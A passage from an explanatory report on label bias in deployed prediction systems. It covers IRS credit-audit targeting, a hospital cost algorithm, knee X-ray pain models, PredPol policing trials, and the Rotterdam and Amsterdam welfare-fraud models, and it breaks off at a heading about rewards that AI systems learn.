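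Switching the target to total underreporting would raise the share of audited EITC returns with substantial business income from 3 to 93 per cent and increase the cost of the audits roughly tenfold. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra unpaid tax found would far exceed the extra cost. But an agency with a fixed number of examiners would have to audit far fewer claimants, at least at first.

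Black and colleagues tested how a limited budget affects the results. Audits chosen by predicted amount cost $500m, about four times what the researchers estimate the IRS spent in an average year. When they limited each model to $125m of audits, working down its ranking until the money ran out, the random forest that predicted amounts found $2.2bn and the one that predicted errors found $3.7bn. The better target lost its advantage because audits of high earners used up the budget.

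The researchers also ranked returns by predicted gain per dollar of audit cost. With this ranking, the models found $19bn to $21bn, but nearly all the audits went to people on low incomes. These totals are probably too high, because the researchers took the amounts from thorough random audits but the costs from ordinary ones, which often check much less. The low cost of postal audits is partly a policy choice, since the IRS treats a missing reply as an admission of error.

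Officials also have a legal argument. A 2019 law requires agencies to report improper payments, and the IRS must submit an annual plan to reduce them. About a quarter of EITC payments are improper, by official estimates, and IRS officials told GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that returns with such high rates need more enforcement (*Tax Enforcement*, 2024). Bryant and Huang reply in *New Evidence on Racial Disparities in IRS Audit Selection* that the reporting rules draw far more attention to refundable credits than to much larger sources of unpaid tax. Elzayn and colleagues add that Congress does not require the IRS to put credit overclaims ahead of other errors.

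Timing may favour credit audits too. About two-thirds of audits of EITC claimants take place before the IRS pays the refund, so it can withhold any amount it disallows. With hidden income, the IRS has to collect the unpaid tax afterwards. The simulations did not account for appeals or for debts that people never pay.

If these audits are meant to stop improper credit payments, then credit overclaims are the true outcome and the model has no target-specification error. The 1.08-point gap under perfect prediction would then reflect real differences in overclaiming. But the IRS defines fair selection in terms of the "likelihood of reporting errors across all areas of potential noncompliance". This definition covers more than credits, though like the classifiers, it concerns the chance of an error and not its size. It supports changing the target for EITC audits, but leaves open whether the IRS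 should also rank returns by amount.

### When no reply counts as an error

The IRS judges its selection system mainly by the *no-change rate*, the share of audits that leave the return unchanged. Officials regard a low rate as a sign of fairness because it means few honest people were audited. But if a taxpayer doesn't reply, or doesn't send enough evidence, the IRS disallows the claim and counts the audit as a change. Between 25 and 36 per cent of Dependent Database audits ended without a reply in fiscal years 2017 to 2022.

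Some of these people were probably entitled to the credit. The IRS's research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, and people on low incomes may move often or struggle to produce documents. A model trained on ordinary audit results could learn to select people who don't answer letters, which would improve its no-change rate. This is label bias in the records themselves, unlike the problems in the two simulation studies.

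It is uncertain how much the missing replies inflate the measured error rate. Officials told GAO that past research did not suggest that large numbers of the people who did not reply were eligible for the EITC. They also estimated that the inflation is similar for Black taxpayers and others. GAO recommended that the IRS calculate the no-change rate with and without these cases, which would at least show how much of the system's apparent accuracy depends on them.

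### What the IRS has changed since 2023

In May 2023, four months after an early version of the study by Elzayn and colleagues appeared, the IRS commissioner acknowledged racial disparities in how the agency selected EITC returns for audit. The IRS then reduced the number of these audits. The division that carries out most of them started 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in fiscal year 2024, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration.

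This cut spares many people an audit but does not correct how the IRS selects returns. If the IRS halved its EITC audits and chose returns as it did in 2014, the gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants would fall from about two percentage points to one, but Black claimants would still be nearly three times as likely to be audited.

The IRS also introduced a new scoring model in 2024. The old one, from 2009, predicted only whether an audit would change a return, and it could give a return a lower risk score for triggering more warning rules. In a pilot, the new model selected largely different returns, and a smaller share of its audits ended with no change. It also selected many people who failed to reply or to send enough evidence, so GAO warned that it might still reflect biases.

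Two further pilots use machine learning. One looks for credit errors of all kinds and would be an alternative to the Dependent Database, so it mainly addresses prediction. The other, which began in August 2024, selects returns for audits of business expenses and explores the finding by Elzayn and colleagues that a broader target would raise more money and reduce the racial disparity. TIGTA expected preliminary results in June 2025. It found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity, and the IRS agreed to monitor the make-up of its audits every year.

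In July 2026, the status page for GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) still listed all six of its recommendations as open. The IRS had said in January 2025 that it would present three versions of the no-change rate in June 2025 and finish checking the reliability of its family databases by July 2025, but the page listed neither task as done.

The IRS has lost many of the staff it would need for more complicated audits. Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site, reported that the agency's examination and collection workforce grew to 27,217 in fiscal year 2024, and that audits of people with incomes above $400,000 rose that year from about 35,000 to 58,000. By January 2026 the workforce had shrunk to 17,517. Audits of the same income group fell by 27 per cent in fiscal year 2025, and new audits of individuals fell by 30 per cent, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite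 record tax collections*.

The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the IRS division for small businesses and self-employed people opened no audits from March 2025 until the end of that fiscal year, and that revenue from all audits fell from $10bn to $6.5bn. In Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, Treasury officials pointed to a recovery, with enforcement revenue up 12 per cent in the first five months of fiscal year 2026. But most of that revenue comes from unpaid balances, and audits often take years to bring in money, so the figure is weak evidence of whom the IRS is now auditing.

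Staff shortages make it harder for the IRS to give up the narrower target, because business income takes more time and skill to check than a child's address. The business-expenses pilot may be a cheaper way to change the target, since it works entirely by post. But if the IRS continues to count a missing reply as an error, it could bring the same label bias into its records of business expenses.

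## Health records: changing the label and keeping the patients

The IRS needs a special programme of random audits to learn what people really owed. Hospitals often already hold several labels for the same patient, such as what an insurer paid, what doctors diagnosed, what a blood test showed and how much pain the patient reported. Researchers can train a model on each label and compare which patients would get help.

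This test, called *label replacement*, changes only the label and keeps the patients, the facts on file and the training method the same. It compares ordinary models that all make mistakes, whereas the oracle test gives a model perfect knowledge of one target. Label replacement shows what an institution could achieve by retraining, but some of the difference between two models may arise because one label is easier to predict.

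### A programme for patients with complex needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that a large US academic hospital used to choose patients for a "high-risk care management" programme. The programme offers people with complex health problems more appointments and extra help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply similar tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

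The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted cost was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctor to consider enrolling them. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients between 2013 and 2015.

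A given score corresponded to nearly the same future cost for Black and White patients. At the median score, the average was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

The score underestimated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

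### Why the costs were right and the illness was wrong

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to possible causes that insurance does not remove, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The $1,801 is a gap in actual spending, so even a perfect forecast of costs would reproduce it.

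Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient, and the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. Even if every prediction is exactly right, a White patient qualifies with four conditions, but a Black patient with four has a predicted cost of $6,400 and needs a fifth to qualify.

Leaving race out of the algorithm did not prevent this. Someone who got little care last year has a short medical record and low past costs, and the algorithm used both.

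The programme's racial make-up would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients were much sicker on average, and the algorithm selected too few of them relative to their illness. But they made up 17.7 per cent of those above the automatic cut-off, compared with about 12 per cent of the sample, so the algorithm might have seemed to favour them.

### Three labels for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted *avoidable* costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores from each model.

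| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but the models differed much less in performance than in which patients they selected. Switching from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for about a quarter less spending and about 40 per cent more active illness, with almost the same avoidable costs.

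The study's best-known figure, a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a different exercise. The researchers started with the commercial algorithm's selections and replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on each patient's actual illness count, which is not available to any forecast, and only replaced White patients with Black ones. The figure therefore measures the size of the disparity, and a retrained model would not be expected to reach 46.5 per cent.

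Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and could have corrected the scores, but they changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that drew patients at random from the same score bands. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9 per cent.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the same patients, features and training process but predicting an index that combined health with cost. With this change, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

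### What the programme is for

Cost was an understandable choice. The programme was partly meant to save money, and actuaries who reviewed ten widely used algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, while increasing spending on services such as primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost would therefore be a better target even for a hospital concerned only with its budget.

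Using any of the three labels also assumes that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. A very sick patient might gain little from an extra nurse, while a healthier one might avoid a stroke. The hospital wants to know how much enrolment would change each patient's health. As with the pneumonia patients in Tal's example, that change depends on an outcome that never happened, so no label in the file records it.

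### Keeping the cost label but removing features

A builder who has only cost data can still change the model's inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this by training two models to predict future costs. They used a synthetic version of the hospital's data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. The complex model had 150 features, including past spending, age, sex and race. The simple model had only the 128 that described current health.

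The researchers counted a patient as high-need if they had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. However many places the programme had, the simple model found more high-need patients than the complex one and also enrolled more Black patients.

Among equally sick people, past spending and demographics indicate who tends to get expensive care, so they can improve a forecast of spending but mislead about illness. Removing the 22 spending and demographic features made a cost model behave more like a model of illness.

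The synthetic records only approximate the relationships in the real ones, so the result needs checking on actual patients. The simple model never trained on the illness label, but the researchers needed that label to find out that the simple model was better.

### Knee X-rays and reported pain

*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* (2024) recommends predicting objective outcomes or what patients report, instead of relying only on clinicians' judgements. Its example is a 2021 study of knee X-rays by Emma Pierson and others.

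Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress. Another is that the standard grades, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, miss physical damage that causes pain.

The researchers used X-rays from 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. They trained a neural network mainly to predict each patient's pain score, with the radiologists' findings as secondary targets, and tested it on 1,295 people whose X-rays were not in the training data.

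On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap by 9 per cent, to 9.7 points. Adjusting instead for the network's score reduced it by 43 per cent, to 6.1 points. The network's score also accounted for more of the gaps in pain by income and education than the grades did.

The choice of measure could affect treatment. In a simulation, patients were considered for knee replacement if they had severe pain and a severe-looking X-ray. Using the network's score instead of the grades raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11 to 22 per cent, while the total number of knees rated as severe stayed the same.

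More than half of the gap in pain remained, so *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* overstates the result when it describes the network as eliminating racial disparities in X-ray assessment. The study also changed more than the label, because it compared a network with human graders. However, the researchers trained a similar network to predict the grades, and it reproduced them closely, so it would probably have explained about as little of the gap as the grades did.

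### Did the network find damage in the knee?

A pain score is subjective, and stress or poor sleep may affect it. The study's design partly guards against this, because the network received only the X-ray and should have learned only the part of pain that shows up there.

That protection fails if an X-ray contains clues about the patient that are unrelated to knee damage. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how easily this can happen by training networks on X-rays from the same collection to predict whether people avoided refried beans or beer. Dartmouth Health reported that the predictions were surprisingly accurate. Eating beans isn't thought to change the knee, so the networks must have used other patterns in the data.

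The pain network might similarly have detected signs of race or income and predicted more pain for some groups. Pierson's team tested for this in several ways. The network's score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education. They also trained networks on data from four of the study's five recruitment sites and tested them on the fifth. On average, these networks explained 31 per cent of the racial gap, compared with 43 per cent for the original network and 7 per cent for the grades.

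The most convincing check used a network trained on no Black patients, so it could not have learned to associate being Black with pain. It still explained roughly a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients explained about twice as much as this network. Some of the increase may come from kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients and some from shortcuts, but these results don't show how much comes from each.

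### Illness that nobody diagnosed

The count of chronic conditions is also incomplete. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that recorded diagnoses can reflect doctors' judgement and limited resources as well as disease. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients were sicker but made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year compared with 4.94), so they had fewer routine chances to get a diagnosis, although they went to the emergency department more often.

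If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, a model trained on diagnoses would still underestimate their needs, and the figure of 26.7 per cent would be too low. Blood tests depend less on a doctor's opinion, but results exist only for patients someone chose to test, so the problem of selective labels returns.

### Choosing among imperfect labels

A flawed label can still help show that another label is worse. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) explains when this is possible. It calls a label such as a test result unbiased if, among people with the same true health, the label does not depend on which group they belong to. If Black and White patients with the same risk score differ on such a label, their true health must differ too, because the label can differ between the groups only through true health.

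Groups that look alike on the label may still differ in true health, because a noisy label can hide the difference. So a hospital can use one good blood test to show that a score is unfair, but it needs further assumptions to show that the score is fair.

A biased label can still be informative if we know the direction of its bias. If doctors underdiagnose Black patients, the true gap is larger than the recorded gap of 4.8 to 3.8 conditions, which strengthens the case against the cost label.

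Mhasawade and colleagues also warn against improving a model's fit to a biased label separately for each group. For example, adding patients' race to a model that predicts cost can improve its forecasts for both groups but make its ranking of patients by illness less fair.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) offers a numerical measure for choosing a label, based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. The researchers tested it on the data from Obermeyer and colleagues. Among high-risk patients, the measure differed between Black and White patients by 0.47 when the label was total cost, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero when the label was chronic conditions.

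The measure therefore pointed to the same label as the earlier study. But among lower-risk patients, the racial differences were significant under every label. A small difference between groups also does not prove that a label is close to the truth, since the records for both can be equally bad. The measure may help to spot suspicious labels, but someone still has to decide what the programme is meant to achieve.

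### Whether tools in use have changed

The manufacturer's 84 per cent reduction came from a test on its own data, and the researchers hoped the result would lead to changes in a future version. It is unclear whether hospitals ever received a changed version. At a Senate hearing on AI in health care in February 2024, Senator Ron Wyden identified the developer as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. Obermeyer testified there that it was unclear whether the algorithm was still on the market, according to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*.

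Better documentation would make such changes easier to trace. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) contains consensus recommendations that dataset makers record who chose each label and how they produced it, and flag risky stand-ins. One of its examples of a stand-in is health-care cost, used to estimate need.

The evidence is clearer for changes to medical tools' *inputs*. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) describes a calculator that estimates the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. The original version put that chance 15–18 per cent lower for Black and Hispanic women than for White women. A 2021 version replaced race with clinical factors such as chronic high blood pressure and performed equally well. Replacing race suits a tool that treats it as a medical fact, but it would not have fixed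 the cost algorithm, which never used race.

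## Policing and welfare systems in use: trials, pilots and investigations

Retraining a model on old records shows whom it would select, but not what happens when officials act on its output. A few police and welfare departments have tested their systems in daily use or released enough data for outsiders to test them.

### Software against analysts in Los Angeles

PredPol's developers ran a randomised trial with the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. In three police divisions, the software and a human crime analyst each marked 20 boxes on a map as likely locations for burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles. A random draw then decided which map officers received that day, and officers did not know there were two kinds of map. Mohler and colleagues report that officers received the software's map on 249 days and an analyst's on 261.

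The software predicted reported crime better than the analysts did. Its boxes contained 4.2 per cent of the crimes reported on its days (81 of 1,938), while the analysts' boxes contained 2.2 per cent of those reported on theirs (44 of 2,015). Chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap.

It is less clear that the software reduced crime. Mohler and colleagues reported a 7.4 per cent reduction, but they did not get this figure by comparing software days with analyst days. For each kind of day, they estimated

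crimes per day = the division's average + β × minutes of patrol in the boxes

On software days, β was −0.00098, or about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol. At the usual level of patrolling, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have 58. On analyst days, β was about half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The random draw determined which boxes officers saw, but not how long they spent in them. Officers visited the boxes when they had time, and they probably had less time on days with a lot of crime. Busy days could therefore have more crime and less patrolling even if patrols prevented nothing. Analyst days would have the same problem, so the difference between the two values of β is better evidence. But that difference, 0.00051, is smaller than its standard error of about 0.00067.

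Comparing the daily totals avoids this problem. Foothill division had 346 crimes on 62 software days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes on software days and 8.9 on analyst days. But the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Preventing an extra 4 per cent of crime would have meant about 80 fewer crimes across the three divisions, and the difference between two totals of about 2,000 typically varies by about 60 through chance alone.

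Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) acknowledged in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the trial was not precise enough to show that the software cut crime more than the analysts did. But CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes, describes the difference as statistically significant.

Five of the trial's seven authors held stock in PredPol, which two of them had co-founded. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* says this conflict of interest is a reason for caution about the result. It also describes a randomised evaluation of a different forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, which found no meaningful fall in property crime.

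### Arrests by race in the same trial

Brantingham and colleagues used the Los Angeles trial to test whether the software made arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did. The table scales up the figures for North Hollywood's software days to match its larger number of analyst days.

| | Analyst days | Software days |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in all three divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
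| Black people's share of arrests, Southwest division | 66.4% | 67.3% |
| Black people's share of arrests inside the boxes, Southwest division | 69.6% | 76.0% |

The researchers found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests across the divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled on software days, but so did reported crimes, and arrests per crime stayed about the same or fell.

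The comparison across whole divisions includes thousands of arrests, but only 3 to 6 per cent of them took place inside the boxes. Even a large change in whom officers arrested there would hardly affect the overall result.

The comparison inside the boxes is more relevant but has too few arrests. In Southwest, the Black share of arrests was 6 percentage points higher on software days (95 per cent confidence interval about −4 to +17 points). The study had no power calculation. It would have needed more than 700 arrests in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 6 points, but it had 102 and 208.

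Even a much larger trial of this design could not show whether either method had the right target. The software used a year of crime reports, and the Los Angeles analysts relied mainly on maps of the past week's reports. Suppose Black people committed half of the offences in a division but made up two-thirds of those arrested, whichever map officers used. The trial would find no difference between the maps, even though arrests under both overrepresented Black people. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis gives no guidance on whether arrests are biased to begin with.

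### What happens when police stop receiving a box

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied the effect of PredPol's boxes in an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, the police added burglaries of homes and businesses to the crimes that the software used. This changed which boxes officers received, but the software kept calculating boxes by the old method in the background. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers received before the change with similar boxes that they would have received after it under the old method.

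Sending officers a box reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, roughly 30 per cent of the average. Crime did not seem to move to the surrounding boxes. The evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose was weaker.

Arrests for serious violence in and around the boxes fell for white people but did not fall proportionally for Black people. Arrests in traffic incidents also rose disproportionately for Black people. The boxes may therefore have both reduced crime and widened racial disparities. Jabri had no data on where officers actually went, so the estimates describe the effect of sending a box, whether or not anyone patrolled it.

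The study also provides rare evidence on feedback. Reports of gunshots, which the software used as an input, roughly doubled, rising by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes. Jabri suggests that officers heard the shots or that residents were more willing to call when police were nearby. These extra reports would tend to bring police back to the same places. But serious crime, most of which the software also used as an input, fell by about six times as much, which would tend to send police elsewhere. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes a department includes.

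### Where PredPol's predictions fell

For *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), journalists from The Markup and Gizmodo analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions they had found on an unsecured server. The predictions covered 38 US cities and counties between 2018 and 2021.

According to The Markup, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted neighbourhoods than of the whole jurisdiction in 32 of the 38 places. The same was true of low-income households in 27 places. The median correlation between the number of predictions and population was fairly weak, at 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for white residents.

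A map of predictions alone is not enough to identify either kind of error, because actual crime may be more common in the places with more predictions. PredPol's chief executive made a similar argument about a 2018 study of Indianapolis, in which a team led by one of the company's founders estimated that the algorithm would have subjected Latino residents to two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. The team found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt the change, which the chief executive said would reduce protection for neighbourhoods with the most victims.

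That defence holds only if crime reports reflect victimisation equally well everywhere. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites a federal finding that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report crimes than white and higher-income victims. If that holds in these places, the software would overestimate crime in poorer and minority neighbourhoods relative to others, though nobody has measured by how much.

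### Plainfield: predictions that rarely came true

Plainfield, New Jersey, bought PredPol's software but, according to its officials, never used it to direct patrols. Officers visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, apparently by coincidence, so the city unintentionally ran a silent test, in which a system makes predictions that no one acts on.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared the 23,631 unvisited predictions from February to December 2018 with the city's crime reports. A prediction counted as correct if police had a report of the predicted type of crime in the predicted place and shift. Fewer than 100 were correct. The success rate was 0.6 per cent for robbery and aggravated assault, and 0.1 per cent for burglary.

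These figures compare predictions with recorded crimes, so they measure capability errors rather than target-specification errors. But they make the software look weaker than it was, because the city had only 336 reports of the relevant crimes during the period, while the software made about 80 predictions a day. Even if each reported crime had matched exactly one prediction, the success rate would have been 1.4 per cent.

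By the same measure, PredPol did not do much better in Los Angeles. It predicted 81 crimes there using about 8,700 boxes, a success rate of just under 1 per cent, although it was about twice as accurate as the analysts. This rate is not strictly comparable with the previous one, because a box in Los Angeles counted as correct if any of three types of crime occurred in it.

The share of crimes that the software anticipated is a more informative measure. In Plainfield, it was 34 of the 336, or 10 per cent. The Markup judged the software slightly better than picking places at random, but did not test it against a simple map of past crimes. Plainfield may also have been a poor place to use it. When police in Elgin, Illinois, complained about the predictions, the company warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

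The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a larger police technology firm, hired its engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

### Rotterdam: a weak forecast of past investigations

Welfare departments have the same selective-labels problem as the tax office. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by predicted risk of fraud and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring each year. An investigation could involve a home visit, and even small errors could lead to benefit cuts or demands for repayment.

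The city had trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations, according to PS News (2023). Each was labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud", but Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* notes that "yes" included unintentional violations. If the city wanted to find deliberate cheating, the label was too broad, because it also covered people who had misunderstood the rules. The model's 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

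The model was weak at predicting even the recorded label. The city's own evaluation found it 50 per cent better than random selection. If random checks found a violation in 10 of every 100 cases, for example, the model's selections would find 15, and the other 85 people would be investigated without a violation being found.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its training data. To isolate the effect of a characteristic such as gender, the journalists made two copies of the data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and compared the model's scores. They found that the model gave higher scores to women, young people, parents and people who spoke little Dutch.

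This method shows what raises a score, but not whether the higher score is wrong. The journalists had no data on the model's accuracy for different groups. They also had no independent measure of who had broken the rules, so they could not separate capability errors from target-specification errors. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after auditors warned that some of its data could produce biased results and that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them.

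### Amsterdam: removing one bias before a live pilot

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that flagged new welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more incorrect applications among those it investigated, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. The model used only 15 inputs, none of which stated a person's gender or ethnicity, and staff could see how each input affected the score. The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

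The training label recorded whether caseworkers had considered an application "investigation-worthy", a judgement the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

Before using the model on live cases, Amsterdam ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model.

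| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests the opposite. When a larger share of a group is labelled investigation-worthy, a model can wrongly flag more of that group even though a larger share of its flags are correct. The figures imply that the label applied to about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones.

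All four measures treat that label as the truth, so the city could not tell from them how much of the 13-point difference was real.

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. It then *reweighted* the training data. Among people labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among people without that label. Before the reweighting, applicants with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western ones. Afterwards, the two rates were nearly equal.

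The correction widened other gaps. The share of flags that were wrong differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants than before, and the model became less fair to full-time parents.

In 2023, Smart Check replaced caseworkers' initial screening in a live pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the Dutch Algorithm Register lists it as April to July. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. Investigations increased, but they were hardly more likely to find a problem than those that followed caseworkers' screening. In November 2023, the city announced that it was abandoning the project.

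The model had learned from data in which most people were investigation-worthy, so its cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which likely led to the extra investigations. This is a capability error, and the city could have reduced it by raising the cut-off.

The change in who was wrongly flagged is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected for the people who applied in 2023, or those people may have differed from earlier applicants. Chance may also have contributed, since the pilot was so short. Because the model had replaced the caseworkers, the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

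Caseworkers were also biased, but in different ways from the model. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and apparently less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. Abandoning the model therefore did not remove bias from the process. To measure the target-specification error in either system, the city could have selected applications at random and had investigators check them without knowing the applicant's nationality or whether the model or a caseworker had flagged the case.

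### Current systems and the EU ban

London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live face recognition in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests, according to the force's annual report on the technology. The force counted 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. These figures show that the matching was very accurate, but they do not measure how many people were wrongly on the watchlist.

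Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict a person's risk of committing a crime based *solely* on profiling or on an assessment of their personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts linked to a crime. It also generally does not cover software that predicts where crime will happen, as PredPol did, because it applies to predictions about people. A model like Smart Check would probably fall outside the ban too, because it is designed to find incorrect applications, which are not necessarily crimes.

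The ban does not depend on how accurate a system is or on whether its label matches what officials want to know. The Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing and welfare, partly address the choice of label by requiring developers to state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure. A developer who trains a system on arrests would therefore have to explain what the arrests stand for, but that explanation could be wrong.

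### How little evidence there is of runaway feedback

None of these studies shows a runaway feedback loop in a deployed system. The urn model and the Oakland simulation show how one could arise, but the Los Angeles trial did not test for one, and Plainfield's police did not follow the predictions. In 11 departments that released arrest data to The Markup, arrest rates in targeted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. That suggests officers may often have ignored the predictions, but it does not rule out a loop in departments that followed them.

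Jabri's study comes closest to testing whether repeated forecasting concentrates patrols. It shows that sending forecast boxes to police changed the kinds of records that the software used, but it does not follow those records through later rounds of forecasting.

Missing data are the main obstacle. The Markup asked all 38 jurisdictions for records of when officers had visited predicted locations, and only Plainfield supplied enough to analyse. Its crime reports did not indicate whether an officer or a resident had reported each incident. To detect a runaway loop, researchers would need:

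- every day's forecasts, including those for places the system did not select
- location records for patrols
- a note of whether police discovered each incident or a resident reported it
- the data used each time the system updated its forecasts
- a separate measure of crime, such as a local victim survey

A department could also randomly withhold some high-scoring boxes from officers. If there were a runaway loop, police would discover more incidents in the boxes they received than in the withheld ones, without a matching difference in the separate measure of crime. A second copy of the model, trained without the extra discoveries, would send fewer patrols to the boxes officers received than the working model, and the gap would grow over time.

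PredPol's software already calculated boxes that officers never saw, so withholding some boxes from officers would be technically feasible. But the test would be slow, because crime in any one box is rare. A department would need roughly 14,000 to 19,000 boxes in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect on crime records as large as the one Jabri found. If it withheld 20 boxes a day, that would take two to three years.

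## What this implies for rewards that AI systems learn

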